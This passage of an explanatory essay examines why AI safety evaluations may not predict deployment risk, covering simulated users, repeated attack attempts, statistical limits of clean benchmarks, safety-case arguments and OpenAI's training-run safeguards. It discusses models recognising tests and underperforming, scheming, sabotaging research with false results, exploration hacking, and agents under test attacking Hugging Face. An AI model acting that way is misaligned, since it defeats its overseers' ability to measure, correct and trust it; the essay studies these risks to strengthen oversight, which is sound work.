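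Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also found that results depend on the choice of simulator. The same assistant succeeded in 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks with one model as the customer and in 75.9% with another. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated users, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the team sorted the tasks by the results of only five runs. If the assistant failed a task five times through bad luck, it would do better on the next attempt.

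The differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way, because everyone drew tasks from the same set. The assistant succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated rates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Failure rates estimated from simulated users can therefore be least accurate for the people a system fails most often.

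In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compare whole distributions of behaviour. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each user's goal to 24 user simulators. A language model described how the user behaved in every conversation, for example how fully they specified a request, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the shares of the groups differ between real and simulated users, with zero meaning that the shares are the same.

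For coding, the divergence between two sets of real users with similar goals was 0.028, while the divergence between real users and the closest simulator was 0.246. For writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411, and the closest simulator had been trained on WildChat itself. A mixture of simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either simulator alone. The comparison between two sets of real users provides a baseline for judging the simulators, and developers could use the same kind of baseline to check whether this month's users resemble last month's.

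Simulated users may still show which of two versions of a system is better, even if they give the wrong rate for both. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses them to test its customer-service assistants. For four versions already in use, failure scores from simulated and real conversations had a correlation of 0.74. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, this correlation could easily be due to chance. Simulated customers also tended to write more, with only 22% writing at most 50 words in total, compared with 89% of real customers.

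Nubank therefore uses the simulation only to choose candidate models, then tests them on a share of its real customers. One model chosen this way raised the share of customers who solved their problem without human help by 8.8 percentage points. Such a trial directly measures the failure rate in real use, but any failure affects real customers. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a bank card that arrives late. The developers of a medical assistant would need evidence that dangerous answers are rare before they could justify a trial.

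## Adversarial users, recognisable tests and the assumptions of frontier safety cases

A random sample of production traffic gives an estimate of how often a model fails for its existing users. The estimate can mislead when a user keeps trying until the model fails, or when the model behaves differently in tests than in use. Both problems matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a single failure could do great harm. Safety cases for these models therefore often do not include the claim that test data resemble operational data, but the claims used instead usually depend on a resemblance assumption too.

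### Inputs that users search for

Suppose that a request for dangerous information has a probability of 0.001 of getting a harmful answer. By the same formula as for a rare failure turning up in a sample, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows the calculation for other probabilities:

| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
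|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 18% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A model in the first row just meets the target of 0.2% used in the earlier examples, but most users who try 1,000 times will get it to fail. These users hardly affect the average failure rate. If a service handles ten million requests a month, 1,000 attempts are 0.01% of its traffic, and one success adds one in ten million to the measured rate. That one answer may still do more harm than all the other failures together.

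To keep the chance of success below 1% for a user who tries 1,000 times, developers need each attempt to have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 test requests without a harmful answer, and those requests have to resemble the ones the user would try.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the figure of 63% can be too high or too low. Suppose the average is 0.001 because one request in 1,000 always works and the others never do. A user who repeats one randomly chosen request 1,000 times then has a 0.1% chance of success. But a user who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts, and once somebody publishes a request that works, other users can succeed on their first attempt.

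Attackers' search for weaknesses also makes the distribution of inputs depend on the model. Roads determine which stop signs a car meets, regardless of the errors its sign-recognition component makes. By contrast, people who attack a language model drop the requests that fail and repeat the ones that succeed, so their requests concentrate on the model's errors. When developers fix one weakness, attackers look for another, so past attacks become a poor sample of future ones.

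A carmaker can exclude French roads from a car's operational design domain, but developers of a general-purpose model can't exclude misuse by declaring it out of scope. Safety standards expect them to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly for frontier models, whose capabilities depend on the prompt, context, connected tools and other systems. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

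### Models that can tell a test from use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much a test can miss if a model's behaviour depends on a hidden condition. The tester sees only the model's answers. The model behaves exactly like a safe one unless the condition holds. The condition has a probability of at most ε for a test input and at least δ for an input in deployment. In m independent tests, the chance of meeting the condition at least once is

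1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ m · ε

This formula does not include δ, the probability in deployment. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tests meets the condition is at most 10%, even if the condition holds in every real conversation.

Srivastava also derives a lower bound on the error of any estimate of the deployment failure rate. The argument compares a safe model with an unsafe one that differs from it only when the condition holds:

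1. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, no test meets the condition, and both models give the same answers.
2. The tester can then only guess which model it is, and is wrong half of the time.
3. In deployment, the two failure rates differ by at least δ · L, where L is the difference between the unsafe model's failure rates with and without the condition. A wrong guess therefore puts the estimate off by at least half of δ · L.

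For at least one of the two models, the average error is therefore at least

(δ · L / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, δ and L are both 1, and there are 1,000 tests, the average error is at least 23 percentage points.

The condition can be ordinary. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then used in a snowy region. Developers can fix that by adding snow to the test. But if the hidden condition is that the model classifies an input as real use, more tests of the same kind don't help, because the model recognises those as tests too. Developers have to make the tests harder to recognise, which raises ε.

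Current models can often recognise tests. In OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 took at most 1.1% of the transcripts from any traditional test for real use. If a model misbehaved whenever it took an input for real use, 100 test transcripts at that rate would have a 67% chance of including at least one case of misbehaviour. But for some tests the share was zero, and tests like those would be unlikely to reveal the problem however many were run.

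These figures show an ability to recognise tests, but the study did not find that GPT-5.2 behaved better when it recognised one. OpenAI nevertheless treats recognition as a risk. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines require developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that would block further work.

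Tests can also miss failures when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Nothing in the published account indicates that the model had recognised the earlier tests. They may have missed the failures simply because a model that works for longer has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

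Testers usually choose each question based on earlier answers instead of drawing questions at random. Srivastava proves that the bound m · ε still holds for such testers in the worst case, where the condition is scattered so that every question has the same chance ε of meeting it. But the condition is then just as rare in deployment on average, so this result does not establish a large gap between test and use. To get a large gap against adaptive testers, Srivastava assumes a trigger that only someone with a secret key can produce. This assumption fits deliberate sabotage better than behaviour a model picks up by accident.

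The proofs also assume that the answers are identical whenever the condition is absent. A real model may break this assumption, for example by mentioning the test in its reasoning. Testers with access to the model's internal activity can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect the condition directly. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the condition is present and when it is absent, then by Srivastava's formula about 39 million samples from deployment and as many from the test are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The probe reduces the dependence on the model's output, but developers still need data from real use.

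### What a clean benchmark can show

Evaluators often report that a model gave no harmful answers on a benchmark. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint by a single author, sets three requirements for concluding from such a result that a model is safe in deployment:

- Statistical sufficiency: the test has to be large enough to distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.
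- Distributional validity: the test inputs have to represent those in deployment. This is the test half of the resemblance assumption.
- Structural generalisation: the model's good behaviour has to extend beyond the particular test items, so that it hasn't merely learned to pass.

Kaur makes the first requirement exact by comparing two hypotheses, that the model gives harmful answers at a rate p or at half that rate. A clean result on n independent tests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

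Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

For small p, this is about e^(−np/2). It equals one half when p is about 1.39/n. With 100,000 tests, which Kaur takes as the practical maximum, a clean result therefore can't even halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Stronger evidence takes more tests:

| Higher harm rate (p) | Clean tests needed to cut the odds by half | To a tenth | To a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
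| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last column applies to a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying unnecessarily. Kaur still sees value in benchmarks. The largest of the eight test sets she examined has 2,100 items, which is plenty for a harm rate of 1 in 100 but far too few for 1 in 10,000.

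The limit of 1.4 in 100,000 depends partly on the choice of hypotheses. If the alternative hypothesis is a model that never gives harmful answers, the limit falls to 0.7 in 100,000. Whatever the hypotheses, a clean result on 100,000 tests supports an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. But protecting against the user who tries 1,000 times requires a rate of about 1 in 100,000, and a clean benchmark of this size gives little evidence that a model meets that level.

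When harm is rare, one harmful answer can be stronger evidence of how often it occurs than a clean result. If the rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, one harmful answer on a 520-prompt benchmark almost doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%.

Kaur's calculation treats the tests as independent, but many benchmarks contain variants of the same prompt. If each template has 25 variants whose results have a correlation of 0.1, then 100,000 prompts provide about as much information as 29,000 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 4.7 in 100,000. Test recognition weakens the evidence more. If a model uses the same cautious strategy on every test it recognises, 100,000 clean results may show little beyond how it behaves when using that strategy.

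The second requirement is harder to meet than the first. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most people do not ask for harmful things. The benchmarks should instead be compared with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. Without a further assumption that links the test to deployment, a clean benchmark result places no upper bound on the harm rate in use.

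Red-teaming, in which people or programs actively try to make a model misbehave, can provide more evidence per test than a fixed benchmark. Kaur uses two probabilities: q₁, that a campaign of attempts succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀). With illustrative values of q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign cuts the odds to a ninth. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to do the same at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If q₀ were 0.85 instead, the campaign would succeed against almost any model, so its failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

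An expert who sends 100 requests and adapts each to the last answer has run one trial, not 100. To repeat the trial, testers have to start again without using what they learned. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting the requests separately.

She acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, since the underlying rule for tests without failures dates from 1983, and that she assumed the harm rates in her calculations. Whether any kind of harm falls below the limit depends on rates that nobody has reliably measured.

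### Claims that a model lacks a capability

Developers can avoid having to predict what users will type by arguing that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all, for example that it can't help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. This is called an inability argument. If it is true, no prompt will produce the harm, so the proportions of different prompts in use no longer matter. Evaluators support the claim through elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of the model with good prompts, suitable tools and many attempts.

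The argument still assumes that the evaluators' elicitation is at least as effective as anyone's in deployment. Users may have more time, better tools or a method invented after the evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues' point about tools and context means that the same model may have different capabilities in use.

Developers can check part of this with a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If the procedure reveals the capability in nine of ten runs on that model, a similar model would have a 10% chance of escaping detection in one run and a 1% chance in two independent runs. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

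The positive control introduces another resemblance claim, that elicitation works as well on the new model as on the reference model. If the new model recognises tests and underperforms while the reference model does not, the evaluators will overestimate how well their procedure works on it. Developers can also count how often outsiders found capabilities in earlier models that the evaluators had missed, which would show how much safety margin the claim needs.

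### Claims limited to a deployment window

A safety case can also limit its claim to a stated period. A 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues, for example, considers whether to deploy a system for a specific "deployment window". A short window leaves less time for users, tools and attacks to change, but developers must still claim that conditions during the window will resemble those in the evaluation.

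Developers can check whether ordinary use still resembles the tests by comparing weekly samples of traffic with the test prompts and repeating the evaluation when new tools become available. Misuse is harder to track. If somebody publishes a successful attack on the second day of a 90-day window, the average conversation may look the same while the risk is much higher. The safety case would need a rule for ending the window early and a limit on how long the developers may take to react.

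In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York object to the focus on deployment in safety cases for frontier models. They argue that these safety cases have borrowed the name of the method without much of its content, and that they present a system as safe because its developers can't find a fault when they are ready to release it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety.

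Their criticism also applies to inability arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Such an argument would have to include a reason to think that the evaluators' attempts are a good guide to what attackers can do.

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in GSN. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events below it: a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a model deceives its developers about its aims. For each event, they argue from controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the weapons example, developers would consider what the training data contain, train the model to refuse, add further safeguards, and record the remaining risk.

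This structure relies less on one final test, but it still assumes that operational data resembles the data used in development. Developers usually use tests to judge whether a training method has worked. Feakins and colleagues cite a result by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for deception, in which a training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the model had learned to recognise the tests, scheming could have fallen by less in actual use. The argument from careful development therefore needs evidence that each control works outside the laboratory.

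### Training that continues during deployment

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose to keep training an AI system while people use it. Their sketch covers one that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the system through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who is right. The rules should make honesty the best strategy for both sides.

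The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate from drifting above a limit during deployment.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The fourth claim is necessary because the other claims limit only how often errors occur. A dishonest system could make its few errors where they do the most damage, just as a determined user looks for the few requests that work. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the sketch to a "low-stakes" setting. One copy of the system only answers developers' questions. Another can run experiments, but only in an offline data centre. It might run for 12 hours at a time, for example, then return a report, after which the developers reset the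 data centre.

With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with a fully aligned system (one that does what its developers intend) over T decisions is of the order of

ρ · k · √T

where ρ limits the loss from any one decision and k is the delay before the system is retrained. The loss per decision is then of the order of ρ · k / √T, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. If a single decision could cause a disaster, ρ is enormous and the bound is useless. A long delay has a similar effect, because the system can repeat an error many times before training corrects it.

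Developers no longer have to assume that deployment resembles the original training, only that work since the last update is similar enough to earlier work for the error limit to hold. They could check this by having people examine a random sample of each new batch of answers before it enters training and comparing its error rate with that of earlier batches.

Buhl and colleagues also assume that human judges are reliable on the relevant distribution of questions, meaning the questions they actually receive. As the system takes on new research topics, developers could test the judges on recent questions with known answers. But nobody has trusted answers to the hardest questions, where judges are most likely to be wrong.

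In debate training, the counterpart to recognising tests is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training does not reinforce them. Its behaviour in the debates then doesn't show what it could do. Buhl and colleagues require evidence that this has not happened, but say nobody yet knows how to get it. They suggest, for example, training one debater further against a fixed opponent to see whether the opponent had been holding back. They do not think the sketch currently supports a strong safety argument.

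### Safety cases for training runs

Frontier models can cause harm before deployment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

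OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers examine the safety case, and each can veto the training run. If nobody confirms an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

A safety case for a training run has to predict the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI faced this problem in August, when it held back its largest planned run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company's plan to use smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour, validate safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. The plan assumes that the runs are similar enough for results from the smaller ones to hold for the larger one. This is hard to defend, because developers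 do larger runs to get models with new abilities.

Developers could test this assumption by increasing the scale in steps. Before each step, they would record a forecast of how often the next model will misbehave, then compare it with measurements from saved versions of that model. A failed forecast would give them a reason to stop before the next step. A series of successful forecasts would support the next one but couldn't rule out a sudden change.

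As a safeguard, OpenAI monitors activity inside its models and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Developers can test the monitors on known kinds of misbehaviour, but the safeguard works only if the monitors also detect the kinds that a more capable model produces. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines recommend attacking the test environment with versions of the model saved during the frontier run. These versions resemble the finished model more closely than an older model does, but the finished model may be more capable than any of them.

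By November 2026, safety cases had become part of OpenAI's process, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI reviews a model's safety before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it moves to outside users. This is closer to the approach that Feakins and colleagues recommend, because the evidence covers more than the final release. Each review also has to justify moving the model to a setting where it has more access.

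OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. This limits the harm a model can do during training, but it also makes training less like deployment, where a model may need the internet to help people with their work. The model could also learn to treat internet access as a sign that it has been deployed. OpenAI can partly check for these problems by monitoring the model while employees use it for practical work, before releasing it to outsiders. But employees are a small and unusual group of users, and few of them are likely to make 1,000 attempts to get a harmful answer.
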